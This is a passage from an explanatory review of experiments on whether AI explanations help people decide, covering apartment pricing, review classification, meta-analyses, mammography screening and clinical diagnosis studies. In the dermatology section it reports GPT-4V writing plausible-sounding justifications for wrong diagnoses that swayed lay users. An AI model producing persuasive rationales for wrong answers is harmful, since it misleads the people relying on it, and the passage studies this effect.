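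In an exploratory analysis, people who had used machine learning for longer read the charts more accurately and were more reluctant to deploy the model. The study therefore shows that technical training does not remove the problem, though it may reduce it. The study had no group that worked without an explanation tool, so it cannot show that the tools made anyone worse at finding faults. Participants judged a whole model, which is a different task from deciding whether to accept one prediction.

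### How far the results carry

The apartment experiments are strong evidence about a narrow situation. The samples were large, and the harm from visible models appeared in three of the four experiments. But the evidence of harm comes from very few apartments, all of which the model overpriced because they had unusually many bathrooms. The participants were laypeople whose pay did not depend on accuracy. An estate agent would probably notice that a one-bedroom apartment with three bathrooms is unusual, whether or not the screen showed the model's weights.

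The model's simplicity matters less than it may seem to, because people with the hidden version had no reason to think it was simple and were in much the same position as users of a complex model. But the visible version showed the actual calculation. Explanations of complex models are usually approximations, such as the weights that LIME estimates, and people might respond to them differently.

Two newer experiments by the same five researchers asked people to predict how many bicycles would be rented in a given hour. In the preregistered study by Bohlen, Kruschel and colleagues (2025), *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion with Transparency*, 280 people had a fairly good model, and about half of them saw charts of how it used the weather and the time of day. Of those who had to choose whether to use the model, 64% chose it with the charts and 60% without, a difference that could easily be due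 to chance. The average error was 109 bicycles with the charts and 116 without, which was also not a significant difference. This agrees with the apartment results for ordinary cases, although the researchers calculated that they would have needed about 1,300 participants to detect an effect that small reliably. Letting people adjust the predictions by up to 50 bicycles made a clearer difference, raising the share who chose the model from 51% to 74%.

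The other experiment gives some support to the opposite view. In *Can Conversational XAI Improve User Performance?*, Kruschel, Rosenberger and colleagues (2026) deliberately trained a model on too little data, so it learned implausible patterns, such as predicting more bicycle rentals in high winds. All 42 participants saw charts of how the model worked and practised on 16 cases with feedback. On new cases, their average error was 99 bicycles, compared with 121 for the model. When asked to identify the regions where the model was weak, they were right 33% of the time, twice the rate expected from guessing.

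These participants corrected the model's mistakes, which the Mechanical Turk participants in the apartment study mostly failed to do, but they had more help. The researchers told them that the model was imperfect and paid a bonus for accuracy, and the model was badly wrong on half the practice cases. No group had a hidden model, so the improvement may have come from the feedback or from common sense about cycling rather than from seeing the model. Neither bicycle experiment compared visible and hidden models on rare, unusual cases, so the evidence that a visible model can make mistakes on such cases harder to correct still comes mainly from the original team.

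## Whether people with an explained AI outperform the AI alone

In the apartment experiments, people with a model did much better than people without one, but worse than if they had copied its predictions. In *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?*, Bansal, Wu and colleagues (2020) reviewed eight earlier studies of explained AI, including the apartment study, and found the same pattern in all of them. They then ran experiments in which people working with an AI had a realistic chance of beating both unaided people and the AI alone. People with the AI did beat both, but they did about as well when the AI gave no explanation.

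### Why a much stronger AI could not settle the question

In one of the eight studies, people tried to spot fake hotel reviews. People alone were right 51.1% of the time, about as often as by guessing. The AI alone was right 87.0% of the time, and people with help from the AI were right 74.6% of the time.

When the gap is this wide, anything that makes people accept more advice will raise their accuracy. One group in the study saw the AI's answer with a heat map highlighting random words. Guo and colleagues, who reanalysed the data, note that this group ranked above the one that saw only the answer, both in accuracy and how much advice it accepted. Random highlights contain no information about whether a review is fake, so they could have helped only by making the answer more persuasive. Guo and colleagues also calculated that even an ideal decision-maker with both the AI's answers and people's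 own judgements would have done barely better than the AI alone, so the study left almost no room for complementary performance, however good the explanations were.

A strong AI may also make few mistakes that people can catch. If people make every mistake the AI makes, they cannot correct it. Bansal and colleagues accepted that a weaker partner can sometimes help a stronger one, but reasoned that explanations were most likely to produce complementary performance when the person and the AI were about equally accurate. If explanations added nothing in that case, they would be even less likely to produce complementary performance with an unequal pair.

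### Reviews and law-exam questions

The experiments used three sets of questions. One set had 50 beer reviews and another had 50 book reviews, and participants decided whether each review was mostly positive or mostly negative. The third had 20 multiple-choice questions for the LSAT, the American law-school admission test. These questions required logical reasoning but no legal knowledge.

The researchers first measured how well unaided people did, then selected reviews on which the AI was right 42 times out of 50 (84%). On the law questions, the AI scored 65% and people in the pilot study scored 67%. The 1,626 participants came from Mechanical Turk. They earned a bonus for each correct answer and learned after each question whether they had been right. For the reviews, they earned a further bonus if they got more than 90% right, which nobody could achieve by just copying the AI.

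Some participants worked alone. Everyone else saw the AI's answer and its confidence, a percentage that the researchers had adjusted to match how often the AI was right. One group saw nothing more, and the other groups also saw one of three kinds of explanation:

- A one-sided explanation supported only the AI's answer. For a review, it highlighted the words that LIME scored as most influential.
- A two-sided explanation also showed the case for the AI's second choice, in a different colour.
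- An adaptive explanation was one-sided when the AI was confident and two-sided when it was less sure, so that people would think harder about doubtful cases.

The researchers suspected that poor highlights might be limiting people's performance, so they added a version of the adaptive explanation for the reviews in which one of them picked out the most convincing phrase for each side. No automatic method produced sensible reasons for the law questions, so all of those explanations were written by hand. The explanations for correct answers were condensed from a preparation book. A researcher wrote arguments for the wrong answers in the same style, so participants who saw a wrong suggestion read an argument for it that sounded like the arguments for right ones.

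### What the explanations changed

On the beer reviews, people alone scored 82% and the AI alone scored 84%. People who saw the AI's answer and confidence scored 89%, and those who also saw one-sided explanations scored 88%. The table compares the three tasks. Its p-values are for differences in accuracy relative to people who saw only the AI's answer and confidence.

| | Beer reviews | Book reviews | Law questions |
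|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy of the AI alone | 84% | 84% | 65% |
| Gain from answer and confidence, relative to people alone | about 9% | 2.2% | 20.1% |
| Adding one-sided explanations | p = 0.24 | p = 0.22 | p = 0.64 |
| Adding adaptive explanations | p = 0.31 | p = 0.28 | p = 0.87 |

Every group with an AI was more accurate than either the AI or people working alone, but no kind of explanation improved accuracy significantly over showing only the AI's confidence. Two-sided explanations did about as well as one-sided ones, and hand-picked highlights did no better than LIME's. For the beer reviews, a rough calculation from the published averages and spreads rules out an improvement of more than about one percentage point from one-sided explanations.

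The confidence score was a hard baseline to beat. In the half of the beer reviews where the AI was more confident, it was right 24 times out of 25. In the other half, it was right 18 times. Suppose someone accepted all the confident answers and judged the remaining reviews alone, with the usual human accuracy of 82%. That person would score

0.5 × 0.96 + 0.5 × 0.82 = 0.89

which is what people with the confidence score achieved on average. The calculation assumes that the doubtful reviews were no harder than the others for people, which may be too generous. Still, it shows how a single number could bring most of the available benefit without anyone having to examine the AI's reasons. Some participants described a strategy like this, such as accepting any answer with a confidence above 85%. The experiments did not include a group that saw the answer without the confidence, so they do not show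 that explanations would add nothing to a bare recommendation.

Overall accuracy barely changed because two effects largely cancelled out. On the beer reviews and law questions, one-sided explanations led people to accept more of the AI's advice, good or bad, which made them more accurate when it was right and less accurate when it was wrong. On the book reviews, however, one-sided explanations improved people's accuracy by 5% when the AI was wrong, meaning they accepted less of its bad advice. Bansal and colleagues suggest that most of the AI's mistakes on book reviews were obvious to people, who then learned to be wary of it.

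Adaptive explanations made people agree less often with the AI's doubtful answers. But the AI was right on 18 of the 25 doubtful reviews in each set, so people who became more suspicious of all of them would lose more right answers than they gained. They needed help to identify the seven mistakes. On the law questions, people who rejected a wrong answer also had to find the right one among the remaining three.

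Participants preferred the better explanations, even though their scores did not improve. For the beer reviews, 70% rated the AI useful when it came with hand-picked adaptive explanations, compared with 57% when it showed only its confidence. Few people seem to have used explanations to check the AI. Of those who mentioned using them, 17% in the review tasks said they had checked its reasoning this way, compared with only 2% in the law task, where checking an argument takes more effort. *In Search of Verifiability* (2023) later argued that whether explanations help depends on whether people can use them to verify an answer.

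Guo and colleagues also applied their framework to the law-exam data. People followed the AI more often than was ideal, but this reduced their performance only slightly. Most of the loss came from accepting advice on the wrong questions, and explanations did not significantly reduce either kind of loss. A newer method from the Epistemic Decisions Lab (2026) at Northwestern University adapts SHAP, the attribution method that data scientists used in Kaur and colleagues' study, to highlight information that people are not already using.

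The law-exam model is now out of date. *AI Achieves a Perfect LSAT Score* (Ku, 2026) reports that a language model answered every question on an officially released LSAT correctly. A person cannot improve on that score, so complementary performance on such a test is no longer possible. The finding about persuasion may last longer, because it concerns how people respond to an argument for a wrong answer, however often the AI gives one. The participants were laypeople, though, and the researchers warn that experts making high-stakes decisions might respond differently.

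### What pooled experiments show

*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combines the results of experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. It includes only experiments that reported the performance of people alone, the AI alone and people with the AI. The search found 5,126 papers, of which 74 qualified. These 74 papers provided 370 comparisons from 106 experiments.

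The researchers found that, on average, people with an AI did 0.64 standard deviations better than people alone, but 0.23 standard deviations worse (95% confidence interval 0.07 to 0.39) than whichever was better, the people alone or the AI alone. Both happened with the fake hotel reviews, where the AI raised people's accuracy by more than 23 points but left them 12 points less accurate than the AI alone.

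The right comparison depends on whether the AI could make the decision alone. If the law requires a judge to decide on bail, a court needs to know whether judges decide better with the AI than without it. If a company could let the AI sort its reviews unattended, it needs to know whether a person working with the AI sorts them better than the AI alone. Published studies may somewhat overstate how much AI improves people's decisions. Vaccaro and colleagues found signs that journals favour studies in which AI helps people, but no such signs when the comparison was with whichever of the person or the AI did better alone.

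When the task was to choose between set options, people working with an AI showed a loss of 0.27 compared with whichever of the two did better alone. When the task was to create something, such as a text or an image, they showed a gain of 0.19. The gain could be due to chance, because it was based on only 34 comparisons, but the difference between the two kinds of task was statistically significant. The researchers suggest that creative work is easier to divide, with the person supplying the idea and the AI filling in the routine detail. In most of the decision tasks, the person and the AI each made the whole decision, and the person then chose between the two answers.

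Who was better at the task mattered even more. When people were better than the AI, the combination beat people alone by 0.46 standard deviations, but when the AI was better, the combination fell short of the AI by 0.54. One group of researchers had used the same design and the same AI accuracy, 73%, for several tasks. People scored 55% alone and 69% with the AI on fake hotel reviews, and 81% alone and 90% with the AI on photographs of birds. Vaccaro and colleagues think that people who are good at a task are also better at judging when to trust themselves.

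Experiments with explanations did not differ significantly from the others on either average, and neither did experiments that displayed the AI's confidence. The researchers concluded that it might be better to study other factors, such as how people and AI divide the work. The analysis is limited evidence about explanations because it compares experiments that also differed in their tasks, participants and AI systems, and because averaging across kinds of explanation could hide the benefit of a helpful one. Bansal and colleagues assigned participants at random, which is a better test of whether explanations cause an improvement, though they covered only three tasks. The two results agree, so it is less likely that either null result is due to its method.

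The average loss against the better party may not have been stable even then. *Confirmation bias* (2025) points out that the 2024 analysis showed no overall effect when restricted to experiments from 2022 and 2023. But in *AutoAnalysis*, their 2026 analysis of generative AI, Vaccaro and colleagues again found a loss, this time in an almost entirely new set of studies. That estimate rests on only 54 experiments. Removing eight outliers reduced the loss from 0.35 to 0.20, but it remained significant.

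In the newer analysis, explanations were associated with larger gains over people alone, but the researchers report no such link when the comparison was with whichever did better alone, the people or the AI. Dividing the work, so that people and the AI handled different parts of a task, was associated with better results on both comparisons. In the 2024 analysis, only three of the 106 experiments had divided the work in advance. In *Addressing the Synergy Gap*, Turchi, Wilson and colleagues (2026) likewise argue that clearer explanations and better-calibrated trust are only part of what a successful combination needs.

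### When a person and an AI can beat both

Campagner, Cabitza and Crupi (2026), in *When Do Humans and Machines Truly Complement Each Other?*, worked out exactly what has to happen for the combination to win. They consider yes-or-no decisions in which a doctor makes a first judgement, sees the AI's answer and then decides. Suppose that a doctor who agrees with the AI at first always keeps that answer. Only disagreements then matter, and in each of them either the doctor or the AI is right. The combination beats both if two conditions hold:

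right answers kept against the AI > wrong answers kept against the AI

wrong answers corrected by switching > right answers lost by switching

The first condition is the rule from the invented flu example, that doctors can beat the AI only if they reject more wrong suggestions than right ones. The second determines whether doctors do better with the AI than alone, since the AI changes their final decision only when they switch to its suggestion. When the AI is more accurate than the doctor, meeting the first condition is enough, because decisions more accurate than the AI's are also more accurate than the doctor's own.

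The researchers applied these conditions to seven medical studies, some with real AI systems and some with simulated ones. The last two columns list the number of cases in the first condition.

| Task | Doctors alone | AI alone | Doctors with AI | Right answers kept | Wrong answers kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Knee MRI | 76% | 80% | 77% | 202 | 238 |
| Heart traces (ECG) | 59% | 70% | 66% | 71 | 102 |
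| Spinal X-rays | 79% | 78% | 88% | 45 | 9 |
| Endoscopy, bleeding | 73% | 83% | 78% | 410 | 649 |
| Endoscopy, small-bowel lesions | 78% | 81% | 80% | 336 | 350 |
| Endoscopy, ulcerative colitis | 83% | 80% | 84% | 494 | 345 |
| Endoscopy, colorectal lesions | 77% | 73% | 80% | 954 | 251 |

Doctors with the AI outperformed both doctors alone and the AI alone in three of the seven studies. In those three, the doctors alone were at least slightly more accurate than the AI, which fits the 2024 meta-analysis. A more accurate AI is harder to beat partly because it is right in most disagreements. On the heart traces, it was right in 173 of 256. The doctors kept 71 of their 83 right answers but also kept 102 wrong ones, so they did not beat the AI.

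Campagner and colleagues call the four failures a "dominance trap", in which a strong AI discourages people from correcting it. But their own counts suggest that the doctors in those four studies deferred too little to the AI, at least on the cases where it could have helped them. When the doctors were wrong and the AI was right, they kept their wrong answer between 59% and 84% of the time. When they were right and the AI was wrong, they gave up their right answer only 9% to 15% of the time. All seven studies used the sequential design, so the doctors may have anchored on their own first answers. A tool that showed its answer first might have led them to defer too much.

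The spinal X-ray study does not fit the simple version of the conditions, because the doctors sometimes changed an answer after they and the AI had agreed on it. They abandoned 16 right answers and corrected 10 wrong ones, a net loss of six cases, which was small compared with their gain on cases where they and the AI had disagreed. The full theorem allows for such changes by requiring the net gain on each line to exceed the net loss from abandoning shared answers.

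Both conditions depend on the two parties making different mistakes. In *When Can Human-AI Teams Outperform Individuals?*, Guo, Wu and Yiu (2026) derive a maximum correlation between the two parties' errors, above which no fixed rule for combining their answers and confidence ratings can beat the better party. The principle is sound, and it fits Bansal and colleagues' book reviews, where the AI helped least and people tended to fail on the same items as the AI. The numerical threshold is less reliable, because it holds only when both partners are right about half the time. The paper is also inconsistent about more accurate partners. Under its formula their errors can be more correlated, but the text states that the errors of near-perfect partners must be almost uncorrelated. The result also does not cover people who reconsider after seeing the AI's answer and arrive at a new one.

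A combination that meets these conditions may still not be worth using. Ferrario, Facchini and Durán (2026) point out in *Epistemology Gives a Future to Complementarity in Human-AI Interactions* that two poor decision-makers can do better together than either does alone and still decide badly. A gain of one percentage point counts as complementary performance even if each decision takes twice as long, and performance can improve overall while getting worse for some group of patients. A doctor also cannot apply the conditions while treating a patient, because they require knowing who turned out to be right.

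### Breast-cancer screening in Sweden

Evidence from routine medical work is more encouraging. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening...* (Gommers et al., 2026) reports a randomised trial with about 106,000 women. In the standard group, two radiologists read each mammogram. In the other group, AI software gave each mammogram a risk score from 1 to 10. Two radiologists read those with the highest score, and one read the rest. Radiologists with AI support found 80.5% of cancers at screening, compared with 73.8% for standard double reading, and raised no more false alarms. Interim results showed a 44% cut in the radiologists' reading workload.

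These percentages are shares of all cancers that doctors found at screening or before the next appointment. Finding more cancers at screening raises the percentage even if some of them would never have caused symptoms. A fall in the number diagnosed between appointments would be more direct evidence that screening had caught dangerous cancers earlier. That number was 12% lower in the AI group, but the difference was not statistically significant.

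The radiologists saw the risk score, and the software marked suspicious areas on the images. A mark shows a radiologist where to look, much as a heat map does, but doesn't explain why the area is suspicious. The radiologist can then examine that area and judge it directly. The trial did not vary the marks and scores separately from the software's allocation of readings, so nobody can tell from it how much each contributed. The allocation may have mattered a good deal, because it divided the work instead of having the software and the radiologists make the same decision on every mammogram.

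The trial also compared radiologists with and without AI, and included no group in which the software decided alone. It is therefore strong evidence that AI can improve on standard practice, but not evidence of complementary performance. To test for that, researchers could set a cut-off on the risk score that produced as many false alarms as the radiologists did, and count the cancers it would have caught.

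## Diagnosing patients with right and wrong AI advice

The results of the Swedish mammography trial are totals for all the women screened, so they do not show how radiologists responded when the software was wrong. To study this, researchers usually have to give people wrong advice on purpose. An experiment without wrong advice can make any persuasive explanation look useful. *Explainable AI decision support improves accuracy during telehealth strep throat screening* reports a benefit from explanations, but the researchers acknowledge that they used only cases with correct advice.

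### A biased model for respiratory failure

In *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients*, Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2023) tested whether heat maps would help hospital clinicians cope with a biased model. The clinicians read descriptions of nine patients with acute respiratory failure, in which the lungs suddenly stop working well enough. They judged whether the cause was pneumonia, heart failure or chronic obstructive pulmonary disease, a long-term narrowing of the airways. According to The Hospitalist, the participants were physicians, nurse practitioners and physician assistants in 13 US states. The researchers randomly assigned 226 of them to see the AI's predictions with heat maps and 231 to see the predictions alone.

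Some predictions came from a sound model and others from one the researchers had deliberately biased. Axios' *AI guardrails can fall short in health care* (2023) describes a model that tended to diagnose heart failure in overweight people. Its heat map highlighted body fat, so evidence of the bias was visible.

Without AI, clinicians were right about 73% of the time. The table combines that figure with the changes in accuracy reported in Axios and in Inside Precision Medicine's *Clinicians struggle to spot biases in AI diagnostic model despite explanatory data*.

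| What clinicians saw | Accuracy | Change from no AI |
|---|---|---|
| No AI | 73.0% | – |
| Sound model | 75.9% | +2.9 points |
| Sound model with heat maps | 77.4% | +4.4 points |
| Biased model | 61.7% | −11.3 points |
| Biased model with heat maps | 63.9% | −9.1 points |

The heat maps did not expose the bias well enough to stop the biased model from misleading clinicians. With that model, clinicians who saw the maps were 2.2 percentage points more accurate than those who didn't, which Healthcare Dive reports was not a significant improvement. Even if the difference was real, it undid only about a fifth of the harm the biased model caused. Unlike the written reasons in Kim and colleagues' experiment, the maps don't seem to have made wrong predictions more convincing.

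This test should have been easy in one respect, because body fat is a poor reason to diagnose heart failure in a particular patient, much like the irrelevant words that Ribeiro and colleagues' classifier relied on. But the clinician has to recognise the highlighted tissue on the map as fat, realise that the model is using it as evidence, and make the diagnosis without the model's help. The accuracy figures do not show which of these steps failed. Sarah Jabbour told the University of Michigan that clinicians have to understand both the explanation and what it is communicating.

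A heat map also covers only one patient, so it can't show a pattern of bias across patients. Each clinician saw only six AI predictions, so they had little chance to notice that the model kept diagnosing heart failure in overweight people. A clinician who used the tool for months might notice the pattern, or might stop looking at the heat maps.

### Intensive-care clinicians and advice on sepsis

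Each patient in the respiratory-failure experiment had a known diagnosis, but treatment decisions often have no agreed right answer, and advice about them can have several parts. In *Ignore, Trust, or Negotiate* (2023), Sivaraman, Bukowski and colleagues asked 24 intensive-care clinicians to think aloud as they treated four patients, drawn from real hospital records, with sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. For each patient, they decided whether to change the amount of intravenous fluid and the dose of vasopressors, drugs that raise blood pressure.

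The advice came from the AI Clinician, a well-known model that had sorted the records of about 18,000 patients into 750 groups with similar measurements. For each group, it chose among 25 combinations of fluid and vasopressor doses by estimating which would save the most lives. The researchers picked moments when its recommendation differed from what clinicians had most often done for similar patients.

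Each clinician treated one patient without AI and one with only the AI's recommendation. For a third patient, they also saw a chart of the measurements that had placed the patient in a group. For the fourth, they saw five possible treatments, ranked by the model's estimates and coloured by how often clinicians had chosen them.

Clinicians made the recommended choice about 42% of the time, whichever version of the recommendation they saw, and 33% of the time without one, so the advice seems to have changed few decisions. With 24 decisions per version, that is ten decisions compared with eight, and the study was too small to rule out a moderate effect of the explanations. Clinicians rated the recommendation 0.83 points more useful on a seven-point scale when it came with the chart of measurements. But everyone saw the versions in the same order, so they may have rated the later ones higher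 because they had got used to the tool.

In the recordings, clinicians responded to the AI in four ways. Seven ignored it in every decision, three took either the whole recommendation or none of it, and two always accepted at least part. The other twelve did what Sivaraman and colleagues call negotiating. They might take the advice on fluids but not on vasopressors, or agree with the plan but try fluids first and add the vasopressor a couple of hours later if the patient did not improve. One clinician, who already agreed with the AI's broad plan, liked getting a specific amount of fluid from it because that left one fewer decision to make.

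Clinicians often had medical reasons for their resistance. Eleven mentioned bedside checks that were not among the model's inputs, such as raising the patient's legs or using ultrasound to see whether more fluid would help. The model's doses also looked odd. It divided the doses in past records into five levels, and because most four-hour periods in those records involved little fluid, the third level was only 75 millilitres. One clinician compared that to "sprinkling water on her". Another said, "I'm rapidly losing faith in Sepsis AI", after it recommended starting vasopressors for a patient whose blood pressure did not seem low.

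The chart of measurements did not address such objections, because it showed why the model had put the patient in a certain group but not why the treatment would suit that group. One clinician wondered why a low level of urea nitrogen in the blood should favour fluids over vasopressors, found no answer and rejected the advice. MYCIN's rule about tetracycline also came without a medical reason.

These clinicians seem less easily swayed than those in the respiratory-failure study. But nobody knows which sepsis treatments were best, so their independence may have protected some patients and harmed others.

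### Written explanations and lay people

*Explainable AI as a Double-Edged Sword in Dermatology* (Xu, Hu and colleagues, 2025) compared written explanations with several alternatives, using images with known diagnoses. It came out as a preprint in December 2025, and *Nature Medicine* published it in August 2026 as *Divergent impacts of explainable AI for dermatological diagnosis*.

In the first of two experiments, 623 people without medical training each judged whether 12 photographs showed melanoma, a dangerous skin cancer, or a harmless mole. The AI was right about ten of the 12. Every participant saw its prediction and confidence. One group saw nothing else, and the others also saw a heat map, three similar images with the same diagnosis, or a short explanation written by GPT-4V, an OpenAI language model that can interpret images.

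The researchers gave GPT-4V the photograph and another model's diagnosis, right or wrong, and told it to explain that diagnosis to a lay person, listing only signs it was certain of. It still produced plausible reasons for wrong diagnoses. In one case, the diagnosis was melanoma but the spot was an irregular, harmless mole. GPT-4V pointed out that one half of the mole did not match the other, a standard warning sign of melanoma.

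According to Xu and colleagues, GPT-4V rarely invented signs in its written explanations. More often, it applied a vague criterion to a feature that was only partly present or hard to see, so checking the explanations for made-up facts would miss much of the problem. Participants had also just read a tutorial on the standard warning signs, and the researchers had told GPT-4V to use the same list, so its reasons would have sounded familiar.

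People were right 69.7% of the time without the AI and 75.8% of the time with it. The table shows how much each kind of advice changed their accuracy, in percentage points.

| What people saw | AI right | AI wrong | All images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prediction and confidence only | +8.6 | −14.6 | +4.8 |
| With a heat map | +9.5 | −15.3 | +5.5 |
| With similar images | +10.9 | −17.0 | +6.3 |
| With a written explanation | +13.4 | −21.1 | +7.7 |

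Forms of advice that helped more when the AI was right also hurt more when it was wrong. We would expect this if the explanations mainly made people follow the AI more, without helping them tell its right answers from its wrong ones. The losses were larger than the gains partly because accuracy had more room to fall than to rise. If people were right about 70% of the time without advice on both sets of images, right advice could add at most 30 percentage points, while wrong advice could take away up to 70.

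People's accuracy depended significantly more on whether the AI was right when they saw a written explanation than when they saw only the prediction (p = 0.03). The evidence for each separate effect is weaker. The explanation's extra gain when the AI was right (p = 0.18) and its extra harm when the AI was wrong (p = 0.11) could each be due to chance.

Whether written explanations are worth having on average depends on how often the AI is right. Call that share *p*. Compared with the bare prediction, a written explanation adds 13.4 − 8.6 = 4.8 points when the AI is right and costs 21.1 − 14.6 = 6.5 points when it is wrong. It comes out ahead if

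4.8*p* > 6.5(1 − *p*), or *p* > 6.5/11.3 ≈ 0.58

At these rates, the written explanation gives higher average accuracy than the bare prediction once the AI is right in more than about 58% of cases. The AI has to be right about 61% of the time before advice with a written explanation beats no advice, and about 63% of the time before the bare prediction does. So whenever this kind of advice was accurate enough to beat no advice, the version with the persuasive explanation would have given higher accuracy. The rates would probably change with a much weaker AI, especially if people found out how often it was wrong.

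In the experiment, the AI was right 83% of the time. For every 100 images, written explanations led to about four more right answers than the bare prediction when the AI was right, and about one fewer when it was wrong. A company that looked only at average accuracy would choose the explanations, but a health service might not, because it may consider a missed melanoma much worse than an unnecessary visit to a doctor. The AI's advice as a whole helped mostly by stopping people from mistaking harmless moles for cancer. It raised accuracy on harmless moles by 11.1 points, but on melanomas by only 0.5, which could easily be due to chance.

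People also seem to have been poor judges of the written explanations. Three dermatologists rated how correct and informative each explanation was. Among the explanations they rated poorly, the written ones still raised accuracy more than heat maps or similar images did when the AI was right. In Columbia DBMI's *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient*, lead author Orson Xu said that a less experienced user may treat the explanation as part of the evidence. His account would explain why a poor explanation could be almost as convincing as a good one, but the study did not test it directly.

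### Physicians who had little accuracy to lose

In the second experiment, 153 primary care physicians had a much harder task. They saw photographs of skin diseases and typed up to three diagnoses, with help from an auto-complete list of 445 conditions. Most photographs showed atopic dermatitis, pityriasis rosea, Lyme disease or a lymphoma of the skin. The AI was right about 79% of the time.

The physicians' accuracy hardly changed when the AI was wrong, whichever explanation they saw. Xu and colleagues conclude that physicians relied on their own expertise. Zewe likewise reports in *The benefits of medical AI assistance vary based on user expertise* that incorrect AI assistance did not mislead clinicians.

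But without AI, the physicians' first diagnosis was right only 11.5% of the time (their top-1 accuracy). If they started at about that level on the images the AI got wrong, accepting every wrong suggestion would have lowered their accuracy by only about 11.5 points, so they could not have lost 21 points as the lay people did.

It is fairer to compare the share of right answers that each group lost. If lay people began at about 70% on the images that the AI got wrong, they lost between a fifth and a third of their right answers, depending on the explanation. The physicians had only 11.5 points to lose, so the same proportion would be about two to four points, too small a loss for the experiment to detect reliably. For wrong advice, the 95% confidence interval for the difference between written explanations and bare predictions ran from 9.3 points worse to 14.9 points better, a range wider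 than the 11.5 points itself.

Accuracy is also a poor measure of over-reliance on this task. With only two options, a lay person who switches to the AI's wrong answer always gives up a right one. A physician who typed "psoriasis" for a case of Lyme disease and then switched to the AI's wrong suggestion of atopic dermatitis would have followed bad advice, but their accuracy would not change. Most of the physicians' first answers were wrong, so accuracy would miss much of their over-reliance, if there was any. To detect it, researchers would have to count how often physicians adopted the AI's wrong diagnosis.

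The clearer failing was under-reliance. With AI, the physicians' first diagnosis was right about 33% of the time, and one of their three diagnoses was right about 60% of the time. Someone who copied the AI's answer would have scored about 79%. Many physicians apparently listed the AI's correct suggestion second or third, below a wrong diagnosis of their own. Their caution would have made more sense in practice, because the researchers had selected cases to reach the 79%. On the full set of test images, the model's average accuracy across the four diseases was only 48%.

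Written explanations helped the physicians least. They raised top-1 accuracy by 17.7 points, compared with 25.8 for the prediction alone, though the difference could be due to chance. One possible benefit was that physicians who saw the explanations matched their confidence to their accuracy better than physicians without AI.

### Medical students on the same task

Lay people and physicians did different tasks, so comparing them is a poor way to measure the effect of expertise. Xu and colleagues therefore gave the physicians' task to 320 medical students. They counted participants as deferential if they gave right answers only when the AI was right. After adjustment for other characteristics, the share of deferential participants was 6.7 points higher among students than among physicians (p = 0.04). The share was lower among people who said they knew more about skin disease.

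This is better evidence that expertise protects people, but the definition doesn't require anyone to have followed the AI. A physician who is right 11.5% of the time and sees two or three cases that the AI gets wrong has roughly a 74% chance of missing all of them without looking at its answers. A less accurate group will therefore tend to look more deferential, whether or not it follows more advice. The analysis adjusted for self-rated knowledge and experience, but not for how accurate each person was before seeing the AI's advice.

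The same problem also affects the study's finding that deferential people were less accurate without the AI. Among lay people, they scored 65.8% and the others 72.5%. Xu and colleagues infer that the users who most need help are the most easily misled. That may be true, and people who know they are weak at a task have good reason to rely on advice. But someone who would have got the AI's hard cases wrong even without its advice would also count as both weak and deferential.

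### Seeing the AI's answer first

Half of the participants in each group diagnosed the image, saw the AI's answer and could then change their own. The other half saw the AI's answer with the image, made a diagnosis, and then reconsidered it after the AI's answer disappeared.

The order made little difference to final accuracy. Lay people who answered first ended up 0.5 points more accurate than those who saw the AI's advice first, and physicians who answered first ended up 2.0 points less accurate, but neither difference was significant.

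Deference changed more, but the evidence for this is weak too. Seeing the AI's advice first raised the share of lay people who were deferential by an average of 8.4 points, but the increase was not significant for any kind of explanation. Among physicians, the largest increase was 19 points, in the group given written explanations. The 153 physicians were split across four kinds of explanation and two orders, with about 19 in each combination, so a 19-point increase is three or four physicians. The supplementary analysis found no significant effect of order on physicians' deference.

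Deference can increase while accuracy stays the same, because gains from right advice and losses from wrong advice can cancel out, as they largely did in Bansal and colleagues' experiments. The preprint's abstract goes further, stating that seeing the AI first led to worse outcomes when it was wrong. Its main evidence is the change in deference, which does not distinguish following the AI from being wrong independently.

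Xu and colleagues recommend that clinicians commit to a diagnosis before seeing the AI's. The idea is reasonable, but their results do not show that it would improve final decisions. Other experiments have tested more directly whether making people answer first helps.

### Why one group of clinicians was harmed and the other was not

Wrong advice lowered clinicians' accuracy by 11 percentage points in Jabbour and colleagues' study, but did not appear to lower physicians' accuracy in Xu and colleagues' study. The simplest explanation is that the two groups differed in how accurate they were without help. Jabbour and colleagues' hospital clinicians were right 73% of the time on their own, so wrong advice could change many correct answers.

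The two tasks also differed in the number of possible answers. The hospital clinicians considered three common diagnoses, any of which might seem plausible for a patient struggling to breathe, so they may have easily accepted a wrong one. The physicians could choose from hundreds of conditions, and some of the AI's wrong suggestions may have been conditions that look nothing like the one in the photograph. Xu and colleagues found that the AI tended to do worse than people when a disease had unusual symptoms or the photograph contained unexpected features, and people can sometimes notice such mistakes.

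The AI's mistakes also came from different sources in the two studies. Jabbour and colleagues built a model that made the same kind of mistake repeatedly, while Xu and colleagues used ordinary errors from a model they had trained to work well across skin tones. Half of the physicians in Xu's study had also committed to an answer before they saw the AI's, which may have made them less willing to change their minds.

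Expertise is a less convincing explanation. The hospital clinicians were diagnosing a condition from their everyday work and were usually right without help. If expertise were the main protection, they should have resisted wrong advice better than the physicians, yet it was their accuracy that fell. The sepsis study shows that experienced clinicians may ignore advice they distrust, but many did so because it conflicted with other information or their rules of practice. Expertise probably protects people when it gives them a specific reason to doubt the AI. A hospital clinician who sees a plausible diagnosis and doesn't study the heat map may have no such reason.

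Specialists can also benefit from explanations. In *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances melanoma diagnosis accuracy*, 76 dermatologists had an average accuracy of 79.9% with AI advice alone and 82.7% with explanations designed to resemble a dermatologist's own (p = 0.013). With explanations, 34 of them did better, 20 did worse and 22 did equally well. Heat maps added less in an experiment described in *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?*, a review of studies with clinicians. AI predictions raised the accuracy of 35 neurosurgeons reading brain scans from 82.5% to 87.7%, and adding heat maps brought it to 88.5%, which was not a significant further improvement. Both sets of averages combine cases where the AI was right with cases where it was wrong, so the dermatologists may have become better at spotting the AI's mistakes or more willing to accept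 its answers.

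## Solving mazes with explanations that are easy to check

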